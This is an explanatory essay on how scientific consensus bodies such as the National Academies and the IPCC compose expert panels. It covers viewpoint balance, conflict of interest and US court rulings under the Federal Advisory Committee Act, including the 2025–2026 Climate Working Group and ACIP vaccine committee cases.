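# Balance and composition rules for expert panels in scientific consensus bodies

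## What a consensus panel is and why its membership is regulated

A scientific consensus body is an organisation that appoints experts to assess the existing evidence on a question and issue a joint report. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine do this mainly for American federal agencies, on subjects from vaccine safety to the Hubble telescope. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does it for the world's governments on climate change. Both have written composition rules, which set who may sit on a panel and what mix of members it must have. New international panels on artificial intelligence now need such rules too, because leading experts disagree about the size of the danger.

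The product of this work is usually called an assessment. IPBES, a biodiversity body founded in 2012 and modelled partly on the IPCC, defines an assessment in its guide for authors as a review and synthesis of available knowledge, together with analysis and expert judgement of it. The authors do no new primary research, though they may re-analyse data or models to answer a specific question. They report how confident they are and where knowledge is lacking, and they leave the choice of policy to governments.

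A panel's membership matters because its conclusions depend on expert judgement. When two studies conflict, somebody has to decide which design deserves more trust, and different people may decide differently. A single author of a literature review makes these decisions alone, and a pollster who surveys a thousand specialists only adds up their separate answers. Panel members, by contrast, have to defend their judgements to each other. In *Fairly Balanced*, a study of US government advisory committees, Brown (2008) argues that a committee's authority depends on its members having deliberated with each other. Committees do vote, but he sees a vote as a practical way to end discussion when time is short, and it does not imply that all opinions are equally correct.

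A consensus panel also differs from a committee of delegates. A trade union official on a wages board speaks for the union, which could reasonably object if the employers persuaded her to change her position. US federal practice separates the two roles. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, explained in 2004 that representatives speak for a group, whereas agencies should appoint experts as "special government employees" and review them for conflicts of interest. Members of National Academies panels serve as individual experts and may change their minds. Each also has the right to publish a dissent, so a panel aims for consensus but may not reach unanimity.

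### Two models

The National Academies, a non-governmental institution chartered by Congress in 1863, appoint a separate small committee for each study. According to *Our Study Process*, their public description from about 2016, staff and sponsor first agree on a "statement of task", the list of questions the study must answer. After that, the sponsor has no control over how the study proceeds. The committee gathers evidence largely in public and deliberates in private. It then answers comments from anonymous outside reviewers, but the sponsor gets no chance to suggest changes. At that time, more than 6,000 unpaid experts a year served on these committees, which produced 200 to 300 reports. Each committee writes its own text, but the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* treats the report as a product of the institution.

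The IPCC selected 743 experts from about 2,827 nominations for its Sixth Assessment Report, according to its fact sheet on author selection, and divided them into chapter teams. Lead Authors share responsibility for a chapter's text, and Coordinating Lead Authors head the team. Member governments oversee the work. There are nearly 200 of them, according to AFP's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock over key scientific report* (2026), though the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave, according to Pulver's *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*. Governments nominate many of the experts, and under the IPCC's procedures they discuss and agree on each Summary for Policymakers line by line. They also decide when reports are due. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on dates for the next reports, according to Carbon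 Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting.

The composition rules differ because the two arrangements raise different suspicions. The National Academies' rules stress independence from sponsors, since readers may wonder whether the agency that paid for a report got the answer it wanted. The IPCC mixes authors from different regions and from developed and developing countries because its readers may wonder whether a few rich countries wrote the report.

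### Why competence is not enough

The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) gives two reasons why appointing the best people in the field is not enough. The first is that the analysis may suffer if the panel lacks a discipline it needs. If a public health study needs microbiologists, epidemiologists and statisticians, and the panel has no epidemiologist, its judgements may be worse however distinguished its members are. The second is that allegations of conflict of interest or lopsidedness can undermine the conclusions of even a fully competent committee. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, issued in January 2026 by the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, repeats the second argument almost word for word.

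Improving a panel's analysis and making its report believable are separate aims, and a selector can serve one to the detriment of the other. A prominent critic on the panel may make the report more believable to the critic's followers without improving the analysis. A panel may also reach a sound conclusion that half its intended audience ignores because nobody they trust took part. Viewpoint balance means choosing members so that opposed positions on the question are both represented. Much of the disagreement over it arises because some people have the first aim in mind and others the second.

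### Four meanings of "balance"

The word "balance" covers at least four things: expertise, opinion on the question under study, material interests, and social or geographical origin. If a consensus body appoints twelve people to assess whether a common food additive causes cancer, for example, the panel could be balanced in some of these respects but not others.

| Sense of balance | What a selector compares | The additive panel |
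|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Disciplines and methods | Three toxicologists, three epidemiologists, three statisticians, three physicians |
| Material interests | Employers, funders, investments | Nobody has a current stake; three members once advised manufacturers, three once worked for consumer groups, six did neither |
| Social or geographical origin | Region, gender, age | Six women and six men, of varied ages, two from each of six world regions |
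| Opinion | Positions on the question itself | Eleven have argued in print that the additive is safe, one that it is not |

The body could truthfully announce that this panel balances disciplines, interests and regions. Ordinary biographies would support this, since they list degrees, employers and countries. Somebody would have to read the members' publications to discover the eleven-to-one split.

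The split is not obviously a fault. The panel mirrors its field if eleven in twelve specialists on the additive think it safe, but if specialists are evenly divided, somebody has chosen the members very oddly, or with a purpose. Readers cannot tell which from the list of members alone, because judging balance of opinion always requires comparing the panel with some wider group of experts, and people can dispute who belongs in that group.

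Official documents tend to blur these senses, mostly through the word "perspective". Brown uses it for the questions, concerns and knowledge that people acquire from shared training or experience. In that sense, two epidemiologists share a perspective even if they disagree completely about the additive. The National Academies said in 2003 that a study may need an "industrial" perspective, but that a member who supplies it draws on knowledge and experience and does not represent industry. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) helps by listing expertise, perspective, objectivity and diversity separately, although it puts strongly held opinions under objectivity and financial interests in a separate part.

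A rule that targets one kind of balance can upset another. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied a rule about material interests when it barred university researchers who held its grants from its advisory committees. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientific Integrity of Federal Advisory Committees* (2020) compares the membership of the agency's Science Advisory Board in 2017 and 2020. Academics' share fell from 79 percent of 47 members to 47 percent of 45 members, while industry's share rose from 6 to 22 percent. The Union is an advocacy group, and comparing two dates cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the officials' other choices. Still, an eligibility rule of this kind probably affects who serves.

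### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is an interest, usually financial, that the panel's conclusions could directly affect. The National Academies' 2003 definition covers any interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage. The test concerns a member's situation rather than her character, so a panellist who owns a large block of shares in the additive's manufacturer has a conflict even if she is honest.

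These bodies use "bias" to mean a strongly held view or a close tie to a group with a public position. A toxicologist who has argued for a decade that an additive causes cancer, and who gains nothing from doing so, has a bias but no conflict of interest. The National Academies expect their members to have points of view, and treat a bias as disqualifying only when a person will not consider evidence against it.

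The IPCC (2024) makes nearly the same distinction in its conflict of interest policy, under which a person who believes a view is correct and does not stand to gain from it personally has no conflict. The similarity probably comes from the rules of the US National Research Council, the National Academies' operating arm. According to a background paper for the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council had pointed to the distinction between strong views and conflicts in those rules when it advised on such a policy.

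Conflicts of interest and biases differ more in their remedies than in their definitions. A conflict normally keeps a person off a National Academies committee, whereas the usual response to a bias is to disclose it and appoint somebody with a contrasting view. The InterAcademy Partnership likewise accepts that a panel may need one view to balance another. This seems reasonable, but it can distort the panel if a selector applies it mechanically. Answering every strong opinion with its opposite moves the panel towards equal numbers on each side, whatever the evidence for each.

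### False balance, in a newspaper and on a panel

That distortion is false balance, which means presenting positions as closer in support than the evidence or expert opinion behind them warrants. The idea comes from the study of journalism, where the usual starting point is *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). *Balance as bias* examined how four leading US newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Los Angeles Times*, *Washington Post* and *New York Times*, covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff found 3,543 news articles through a database search, leaving out opinion pieces, and took every sixth one for a sample of 636. They then sorted the relevant articles by how each treated the human contribution to warming.

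Of the 340 articles that dealt with this question, 52.65 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Another 35.29 percent reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the scientific discussion. A further 6.18 percent stressed doubt about a human role, and 5.88 percent presented only the case for one. Boykoff and Boykoff took the scientific position mainly from IPCC reports. Coverage did not differ significantly from that position in 1988 and 1989, but it did in every year from 1990 on.

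Boykoff and Boykoff used the terms "balance as bias" and "informational bias". The label "false balance" appears in later discussion, such as Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the study's main finding but objects that part of the analysis conflates what the science says with what ought to be done about it. This objection seems right. On a second measure, the study classed 78.20 percent of 367 articles as balanced between cautious or voluntary action and urgent or mandatory action, and treated that too as a departure from scientific consensus. But how fast to act depends partly on values, and the IPCC's own reports are supposed to be neutral on policy. The figure of 52.65 percent does not have this problem, but people sometimes read it too broadly, since the study measured what newspapers printed and not what their readers came to believe.

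Giving two views equal representation is less risky on a panel than in a news article in one respect and more risky in another. A reader of the article sees the two views side by side, with little help in weighing them. Equal seats on a panel need not lead to an even-handed report, because six members on each side may argue for a year and then sign a report which finds that the evidence strongly favours one side. But a sceptic quoted in an article has no say over the rest of the story, while a sceptic on a panel helps to write the report, can bargain over its wording and can attach a dissent to it. Whatever he gets into the text also carries the panel's reputation.

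The harder difference is that a body composing a panel on a new subject has no existing assessment to judge balance against, because producing one is the panel's job. Boykoff and Boykoff could call the coverage unbalanced because the IPCC had already assessed the evidence. According to an explanation they cite, journalists fall back on balance because they have neither the time nor the expertise to check scientific claims themselves. Selectors may have the expertise, but they still have to choose members before the panel has assessed the evidence.

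At the National Academies, staff use the statement of task to work out which perspectives a committee needs, and the standard is that the relevant points of view should be reasonably balanced "in the Academies' judgment". The selectors therefore have to estimate which views are credible with less evidence than the panel will have when it finishes. If they misjudge, they could leave out the person best able to explain a view that later proves correct, or give a weakly supported position a share in the drafting and the standing that comes with a joint report.

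## What US law means by a fairly balanced committee

Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has required any committee that advises the US government to have a "fairly balanced" membership, judged both by the points of view its members hold and by the work the committee has to do. It also requires safeguards so that a committee's advice "will not be inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The appointing authority is whoever picks the members, so Congress evidently foresaw that a cabinet secretary might fill a committee with people who already agreed with him.

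Congress was also concerned about industry influence. The appeals court decision in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (Friedman, Silberman and Edwards, 1989) quotes an example from the House report on the bill. Federal officials had met an advisory council to discuss a proposed questionnaire on industrial wastes. Everyone on the council's side came from industry, and no conservation, clean water or consumer group attended.

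The Act does not define "fairly balanced", as the Ninth Circuit (2008), a federal appeal court, noted in a dispute over trade advisory committees. The Act's wording is also firmer for some committees than for others. The National Academies' *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Federal Advisory Committee Members* (2005) describes the requirement as clear for committees that Congress establishes. For committees that the President or an agency creates, the Act calls the same requirements "guidelines", which officials shall follow "to the extent they are applicable". Government lawyers once argued that this wording imposed no obligation on the President, but the judge did not need to decide the point.

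### Which committees the Act covers

Under the definition quoted by Judge Gesell (1983) in *Nat. Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, a group counts as an advisory committee, whether it is called a board, council, panel or task force, if a statute creates it or if the President or an agency "established or utilized" it to obtain advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* adds that at least one member must come from outside the federal government. A committee that meets the definition must have a balanced membership, announce its meetings, hold them in public and open its records.

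The Act does not cover some groups that look like advisory committees. Gesell held that it did not apply to task forces that only gathered facts and drafted proposals for a parent committee, because they were doing staff work. Section 15 of the Act sets separate terms for the committees of the National Academies. The Act does not apply to a panel that an international body appoints for its own purposes, but the American cases are still useful there because the judges had to work out what "balanced" could mean in practice.

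### Balanced for which job?

In 1982 President Reagan set up a committee of up to 150 members, later 170, to find savings in federal programmes. Virtually all of the members were executives of major corporations, while one came from the labour movement and two were academics. The National Anti-Hunger Coalition and several people who received federal food aid sued, because the committee included no public interest advocates and nobody who relied on the benefits it might recommend cutting.

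Gesell rejected the claim in February 1983. He reasoned that Congress had tied balance to a committee's function, which avoided the need for a seat for every point of view on federal finances. 150 people would have been far too few for that. Reagan's committee had the narrow function of applying the management experience of large private organisations to the government, so people who had managed such organisations were suitable members. In Gesell's view, adding people who received food aid would have changed the committee's job without balancing its views.

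In April the committee went beyond management and approved recommendations to repeal three provisions of the food aid laws, including the one that guaranteed a minimum benefit of $10 a month in the Food Stamp Program. The plaintiffs returned to court, and in July Gesell agreed with them about these recommendations. He held that they were matters of general policy because they would have removed people's statutory rights, and that the committee was unbalanced for such matters, though it was balanced for questions of management. He declared the three recommendations unlawful but let the committee's other food aid proposals stand.

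This approach is sensible, but the official who appoints a committee usually also defines its function. A president who wants a one-sided committee can therefore partly achieve that by giving it a one-sided question. Edwards mentions a 1988 case in which the court held that a presidential commission on privatisation did not need a critic of privatisation, because its main task was to report which federal activities belonged in the private sector, not to consider whether privatisation was a good policy.

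### Can a court apply the clause at all?

In the food aid case, the appeal court had remarked that Congress wanted people directly affected by a committee's work to have "some representation" on it, although no individual had a right to a seat. Public Citizen and other consumer groups relied on this remark when they sued over a committee that advised the Department of Agriculture on microbes in food. The committee had 18 members when the case began: six from food companies, six from federal agencies, two from food research firms, two professors and two state officials. All had extensive backgrounds in food microbiology, but none worked for a consumer or public health organisation. While the appeal was pending, the department appointed six more people, including a medical school professor whom Public Citizen had recommended.

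Friedman thought the committee was lawful. He described its work as highly technical and concluded that such a committee could have a fair balance of viewpoints without any consumer advocates. In his view, the appointing official could largely decide how to achieve that balance. He also thought that two of the original members, a state official responsible for consumer protection and a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control, could fairly be seen as representing consumers' interests.

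Silberman voted for the same result on the ground that no court could apply the clause. He argued that somebody must first choose which points of view to balance, and that the possible ones are "virtually infinite". The choice is therefore political, like a congressional chairman's choice of witnesses. He doubted that a court could manage even with only two or three relevant views that everybody agreed on as the relevant ones, because it would still have to decide whether one member for each view was enough or fairness required an even split, and whether one especially persuasive member could make up for being outnumbered. On consumer representatives, he pointed out that everybody eats and that people disagree about whether more regulation is good for consumers.

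Edwards dissented, writing that courts often enforce vague standards and that the difficulty of defining fair balance exactly may justify deferring to officials but not ignoring the requirement. He also disagreed with Friedman about the committee's function. He thought its recommendations on food contamination involved complex policy choices that directly affected the public, so a committee with no consumer representative was unbalanced.

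The government won two to one, but the two judges who sided with it, Friedman and Silberman, gave incompatible reasons. The wider case law has remained about as uncertain. According to Walters's law review article *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the usual positions are that courts cannot review balance at all or that they can do so only with great deference to the agency.

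Silberman's argument is hard to answer when the complaint is about proportions. If a committee has four members who favour stricter limits on a chemical and eight who do not, the Act contains no standard for deciding whether a judge should order the appointment of a fifth. The argument is less convincing when nobody on a committee understands the subject, or when every member holds the view the appointing official wanted. A judge can recognise those cases without deciding the ideal composition of the committee.

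### Opinions, interests or expertise

Part of the disagreement between Friedman and Edwards was about what the clause is supposed to balance. Brown examined how legislators, courts and agencies had interpreted the clause and found a double standard, in which officials assess the members they classify as experts by professional competence and the members they classify as representatives by political interests.

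Agencies have sometimes misclassified committee members. In its 2004 review, the GAO found that some agencies had appointed specialists as "representatives" of their own fields of expertise, which exempted them from conflict of interest review. Officials at the federal ethics office agreed that this practice was inappropriate.

Neither classification requires anyone to find out what an expert thinks about the question under study. Edwards believed that Congress intended this and wanted officials and courts to judge balance by members' "employment status and background, not their professed personal opinions". Such a rule makes practical sense because an official who has to ask every candidate for an opinion can easily use the answers to select allies. But background is an imperfect guide to opinion, and a court that looked only at careers would not notice a split like the one on the food additive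 panel.

### The Climate Working Group

In March 2025 Chris Wright, the US Secretary of Energy, convened five people to write a report on climate science. All five were known for their scepticism about the subject, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, an academic record of the case. They worked in secret, and the department published their report on 29 July, the same day the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 Endangerment Finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The proposal cited the report 22 times, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026).

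The Environmental Defense Fund describes the members as "climate action opponents", but it was one of the two organisations that sued. Maize (2026), in *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*, a post on an energy industry site, calls them credentialed and credible but agrees that Wright chose experts he knew shared his views. The obvious problem with this group was therefore that its members shared similar views, not that they lacked qualifications.

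Wright's stated purpose was to "provide clarity and balance", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. On this view, one panel can balance a debate by offsetting other panels, but FACA requires each committee's own membership to be balanced.

The government's main defence was that the Act did not apply because the group had only "assembled to exchange facts or information", which the Act allows without the usual formalities. In September 2025, Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts rejected this defence, holding that the exemption did not cover a defined, organised group like this one. But he refused a preliminary injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he reasoned that the plaintiffs had already submitted comments on the group's findings and could challenge any later government action that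 relied on those findings.

On 30 January 2026 Young ruled for the plaintiffs in a four-page order. In a passage that Maize quotes, he wrote that the Department of Energy "had not denied" the allegations that the group had broken the rules on open meetings, open records and "fair balance and influence", so the violations were "established as a matter of law". He found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken the Act, and dismissed the EPA from the case.

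The plaintiffs clearly won, but the ruling is weak precedent on how to compose a committee. The department lost on balance because it did not contest the allegation, so Young did not have to identify the relevant points of view, compare the five members with the wider field of climate science, or decide whether adding one or three mainstream climatologists would have cured the defect. The remedy did not add any members either. The report had been public for six months when Young, according to the Climate Litigation Database, said he was satisfied that the government had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information by disclosing its records.

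### The vaccine committee

The more informative ruling came from the same court six weeks later and concerned the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later announced the first replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, arguing that the new members lacked the necessary expertise and that most shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines.

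In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Murphy (2026) decided on 16 March that the plaintiffs would probably win. Much as Gesell had done in 1983, he worked from the committee's function, which for ACIP is to advise on the use of vaccines. Under federal regulations, a committee that needs technical expertise should include people with qualifications relevant to its tasks. ACIP's charter requires members who know about immunisation practice, the clinical use of vaccines, vaccine research or the assessment of vaccine safety. Murphy then reviewed each member's biography.

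Murphy found that, of the 15 people on the committee, "only six appear to have any meaningful experience in vaccines", and he called this the most generous reading. Six others, including a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon, appeared to have no relevant expertise. The remaining three had arguably relevant experience that did not amount to expertise. One of them was a professor of operations management with two papers on vaccines, both from 2025, and another had worked on mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s. The count of six included two members whom Kennedy had appointed after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and whom Murphy assumed were qualified. Of the 13 members whose records he examined, only four appeared to have meaningful experience in vaccines.

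Murphy connected these gaps to balance in two ways. The simpler argument, based on the second half of the clause, is that a committee is not balanced in terms of the functions it has to perform if most members know little about vaccines. He also argued from the first half that people who are not experts in a subject do not represent "points of view within the relevant expert community", so a committee of them cannot offer a fair balance of such views. On this reading, only the views of people who know the subject count, and an outsider's disagreement with them does not make a technical committee more balanced.

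That is a narrower idea of balance than some members of Congress had in 1972. Edwards quotes a legislator who introduced debate on the bill and hoped the clause would ensure that committees on medical research "will not be all scientists, physicians, or medical men". ACIP's membership plan also mentions consumer issues and the perspective of state health departments as things to balance. A committee can satisfy both ideas if it has enough specialists to do its work and some other members, but Murphy's reasoning gives priority to the specialists.

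Murphy treated the selection process as further evidence. Choosing ACIP members had traditionally taken about two years. The committee's plan called for a broad email appeal for candidates, and a steering committee reviewed each applicant's CV, letters of recommendation and conflict of interest forms. Kennedy's department had taken less than four months even on the most favourable assumptions, and had not published the usual notice inviting nominations. It did not explain why it had departed from its own procedures. Murphy concluded that the department had paid little if any attention to FACA's requirements.

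The judge did not decide whether the new members shared Kennedy's views. He had already found a probable violation, so he saw no need to consider whether Kennedy had exercised inappropriate influence. He therefore did not test the critics' loudest accusation, that Kennedy had packed a scientific committee with his allies. His finding also did not depend on the members being unanimous, and in December 2025 they had split 8 to 3 over a hepatitis B vaccine for newborns.

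The plaintiffs asked Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government asked him to suspend only as many members as necessary to restore balance, which would have required him to say how many that was. He refused both requests. His finding, he explained, rested "not on a mathematical formula" but on the committee's overall composition and the unexplained departure from its membership plan. He suspended the appointments of all 13 members whom the plaintiffs had challenged, along with every vote the new committee had taken, and left the department to choose again. If he had picked individuals to remove, he would in effect have been selecting the committee himself. The ruling was provisional because he was judging, on an incomplete record, who would probably win, and he acknowledged that the department might produce better evidence of the members' expertise.

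### What the clause leaves open

The clause works best against a committee whose members are not qualified for its task, because a judge can compare their biographies with the charter without taking a position on vaccines. It works less reliably against a uniform committee. Reagan's executives were acceptable for questions of management but not of food policy, and the balance of the five-member Climate Working Group was never tested in argument. A uniform panel seems to be unlawful only when its function plainly calls for views that it lacks, and officials have considerable freedom in describing that function.

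No judge in these cases said how many seats a view should get. Silberman thought the question unanswerable, and Murphy declined to answer it. He cited an earlier ruling by the First Circuit, the appeal court above his own, that there are many "different balances that can be struck in a committee's membership". A court applying FACA would very probably leave alone the food additive panel described earlier, with eleven qualified members who think the additive safe and one who does not. It would probably also leave alone a panel split six to six. Both might well be true whether specialists in the field were evenly divided or overwhelmingly on one side. The whole dispute about viewpoint balance is over choices that the law leaves to the selector.

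An agency can narrow that range by making specific promises. Guidance from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees, explained how to write a membership balance plan, the document in which an agency sets out the expertise and perspectives a committee needs. Murphy relied heavily on ACIP's plan because it let him hold the department to a standard it had set itself. Federal regulation used to require such plans, but Murphy notes that the government removed the requirement in December 2025. ACIP still had its plan, but a new committee may have none, and a judge would then have less to compare its membership with.

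## How the National Academies compose a committee

The National Academies' committees have their own section of FACA, which Congress added because of a court ruling. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group, had argued that FACA applied to an Academies committee that revised a guide to the care and use of laboratory animals. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* (1997), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, reasoning that the government had "utilized" the committee. Under that ruling, Academies committees working for federal agencies would have had to deliberate in public.

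Congress changed the law later that year. The Act's definition of an advisory committee now excludes any committee that the National Academy of Sciences creates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. The Academies also accepted duties under a new section 15. The National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, a set of guidance documents mostly from 2005, describes this as a bargain that protects the Academies from government control but requires them to give the public access to their committees' activities.

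Section 15 restricts federal agencies. As the National Academies explained in 2003, an agency may use advice from a committee that the Academies created under an agreement with a federal agency only if the Academies met certain conditions and no federal official managed or controlled the work. The federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reproduces the conditions on appointments. The Academies must publish the names and brief biographies of the people they appoint or intend to appoint. They must also give the public a reasonable opportunity to comment, before the appointments if practicable and immediately afterwards if not. They must make their "best efforts" to avoid conflicts of interest, to exercise independent judgement, and to ensure that the membership is "fairly balanced" as they judge appropriate to the committee's functions.

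Section 15 sets a looser test of balance than FACA's general clause sets for government committees. The general clause mentions both points of view and functions, whereas section 15 mentions only functions and lets the Academies decide what is balanced. Judge Silberman thought no court could review that kind of decision, and a critic would probably find it very hard to win a lawsuit about balance alone.

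### From the question to the finished report

The National Academies set out the order of their steps in about 2016, and most of it matches the 2005 guidance. The table also gives the current length of the comment period and the current process for approving reports.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of task | Staff, board members and the sponsor work out the questions, duration and cost | Executive Committee of the National Research Council's Governing Board |
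| Search | Staff collect suggestions and recommend a slate of nominees | Staff, with oversight from the relevant boards |
| Provisional committee | Officials at several levels review the slate | President of the National Academy of Sciences |
| Public comment | The Academies post names and biographies for 20 days | Nobody outside the Academies; comments are advisory |
| First meeting | Members discuss balance and conflicts in private | Academies officials, who investigate any problem |
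| Changes and final approval | The Academies may add or replace members | The same president, as chair of the National Research Council |
| Review | Outside experts comment on the draft and the committee responds | Volunteer monitors, then the Office of Peer Review |

The Executive Committee often changes a proposed statement of task and occasionally turns a study down. According to the 2005 guidance, it considers whether the question is important and timely, and whether enough scientific knowledge exists to support a study. The National Academies' current principles likewise rule out work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". The Academies may therefore decline a study of a new and disputed subject before anyone has to choose the committee's members.

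If committee members later find the statement of task inadequate, they must petition the Executive Committee to change it. The National Academies warn that a committee well balanced for its original task may not be balanced for the modified one. Judge Gesell had reached a similar conclusion about President Reagan's committee of executives.

Staff look for 10 to 20 committee members by reading the scholarly literature and consulting Academy members, other authorities and professional associations. Sponsors, interest groups and members of the public may also suggest names, but only the Academies choose the members. Senior officials approve or change the slate that staff recommend, but they may not notice that a view is missing if staff never approached anyone who holds it. Staff therefore probably have more influence over the mix of opinions than their rank suggests.

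The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves the provisional slate and, as chair of the National Research Council, has final authority over appointments under the 2003 policy.

After the provisional appointments, the public has 20 calendar days to comment, and the period starts again if new members join. The National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* says the comments help show whether the committee has the necessary expertise and whether members' "points of views" are "adequately balanced". The Academies therefore check the balance of opinion, a test that section 15 leaves out. But commenters may not be able to learn a member's views from a biography, as the food additive panel showed.

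By the first meeting, each member has declared financial interests, relationships and public statements on a confidential form. The members discuss this information in a closed session and repeat the discussion every year. Under the 2005 guidance, the chair should also have each member briefly describe, at the first open meeting, any background and previously stated positions that seem relevant. A closed session may encourage members to be frank about each other's biases, but outsiders cannot tell how seriously members took the discussion.

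At this point, officials may ask a member with a conflict to resign, but they usually correct an imbalance by adding members. This avoids dismissing qualified volunteers for their opinions and is faster than starting again, but it leaves the original majority in place. If the Academies added two doubters to the additive panel, it would have eleven members who think the additive is safe and three who do not. The procedure includes no standard for judging whether two additions are too few or too many.

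The Academies try to recruit external reviewers with a range of views. The reviewers consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound, "not whether they concur with the findings", according to the National Academies' review guidelines. The committee has to answer every comment but does not have to agree. Volunteer monitors decide whether the answers are adequate, and the Office of Peer Review then determines whether the report can be released. Reviewers can expose a weak argument, but they cannot make up for a missing committee member, because they do not take part in the deliberations and have no right to attach a dissent.

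### The five considerations

Since 7 September 2021, a single policy has covered the composition of all committees that produce findings, conclusions or recommendations. The version online in November 2025 still carried that date. In it, the National Academies ask selectors to consider:

- Expertise: whether the committee has the knowledge the task requires, with an appropriate balance among disciplines.
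- Perspective: whether it has "an appropriate range of perspectives", which people acquire through their knowledge and experience.
- Objectivity: whether the members can approach the issues with open minds.
- Diversity: the mix of race and ethnic origin, gender, sexual orientation, age, employment sector and location, among other things.
- Academy membership: the value of including people whom the three Academies have elected as members.

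The policy does not rank these considerations, though they can conflict. Academies usually elect people who already have distinguished records, so a selector who favours their members may get a more senior committee and miss newer perspectives. The policy also requires that members be able to work together "through cooperative, respectful discourse". That is sensible for a group that must write a joint report, but a selector could use it to exclude a dissenter who is merely awkward.

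Only the diversity item names groups to compare the committee with. It calls for members who reflect the diversity of the expert communities they come from and of the communities with a stake in the outcome. The policy names no comparison group for opinion. A selector has some idea of how many women or industry scientists would be representative of the field, but no guidance on how many people who doubt the additive's safety would be.

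The National Academies revised some related documents in January 2025. One of them, the *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), is dated 30 January and applies to boards that oversee the Academies' programmes. Its "Background" item mentions age, employment sector and location but not race or gender. Miller and Rabin reported in the *New York Times* that the Academies' priorities changed abruptly on 31 January, and that they closed their diversity office shortly after receiving a "stop work" order from the Trump administration. Selectors may therefore give less weight to race and gender than the 2021 text implies, even for study committees.

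### Strong views and open minds

The Academies' main rule on opposed opinions is in the objectivity item. They may appoint someone who has strong views, or who is close to a group with a strong position, as long as that person is open to new information that could change their mind. But the Academies may then need to appoint "other members with contrasting views to maintain balance".

The 2003 policy had a stricter test for exclusion than the 2021 text. It ruled out anyone who was totally committed to one point of view and unwilling to consider contrary evidence, and also anyone "reasonably perceived to be unwilling". The 2021 text omits the reference to perception. The omission protects candidates who have an unfair reputation for stubbornness, but it leaves selectors to judge a state of mind, and hardly anyone who wants to serve will say they are closed to new evidence. A better indication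 might be whether the candidate has ever revised a published position or answered the best evidence against it.

The two policies also differ in what they try to balance. In 2003 the National Academies wrote of "potentially biasing backgrounds or professional or organizational perspectives", and gave the example of a consultant to an aerospace company who might serve on a broad study of future space missions. A selector could apply this largely from CVs, much as Judge Edwards recommended for government committees. The 2021 text refers to contrasting views, so the selector has to find out what candidates think. The change brings the Academies closer to viewpoint balance, but the new wording is more tentative. In 2003 they called balancing members' backgrounds "often necessary", whereas they now say only that members with contrasting views "may be necessary".

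The policy does not specify how different a contrasting view has to be. Suppose the Academies appoint a toxicologist who has argued for ten years that the additive causes cancer. They could balance her with someone who has argued for just as long that it is harmless, or with someone who thinks the existing studies are too weak to settle the question. Either choice seems to satisfy the policy, but appointing the committed opponent sets two advocates against each other and may give the claim of harmlessness more prominence than it has in the field.

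The 2005 guidance says committees should try to reach consensus, but "not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions". If members still disagree at the end, it says, explaining the disagreement may be more useful than a unanimous report with very little in it. The guidance describes studies of risk as among the most difficult and controversial, because members have to rely more on judgement when the data are incomplete. It asks for special care in assembling committees for these studies, discussing members' biases and handling minority opinions.

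The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took the opposite approach to strong views in the panels of 12 to 16 people it used to convene to write consensus statements on medical topics. Under NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, panellists could know the general subject but must not have published on the specific topic or publicly stated an opinion about it. This rule removes the need to balance known opinions against each other, but it also excludes most of the people who know the evidence best, and panellists may still have opinions they have never expressed. The Academies' rule makes more sense where few people understand the subject and nearly all of them have taken a position.

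### What the rules leave to judgement

The National Academies' rules set no quota for members with contrasting views, so a committee of twelve could comply with one such member or six. The *Policy Statement on Objectivity Independence and Excellence* (2024) commits the Academies to "convening experts with differing views and perspectives", but it does not give a number either.

The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* asks nominees to list statements and publications that take a position on a central issue. But the rules include no method for measuring views, and they do not require anyone to sort these positions into categories, count how many members hold each, or compare the counts with opinion in the field. Staff might do this informally.

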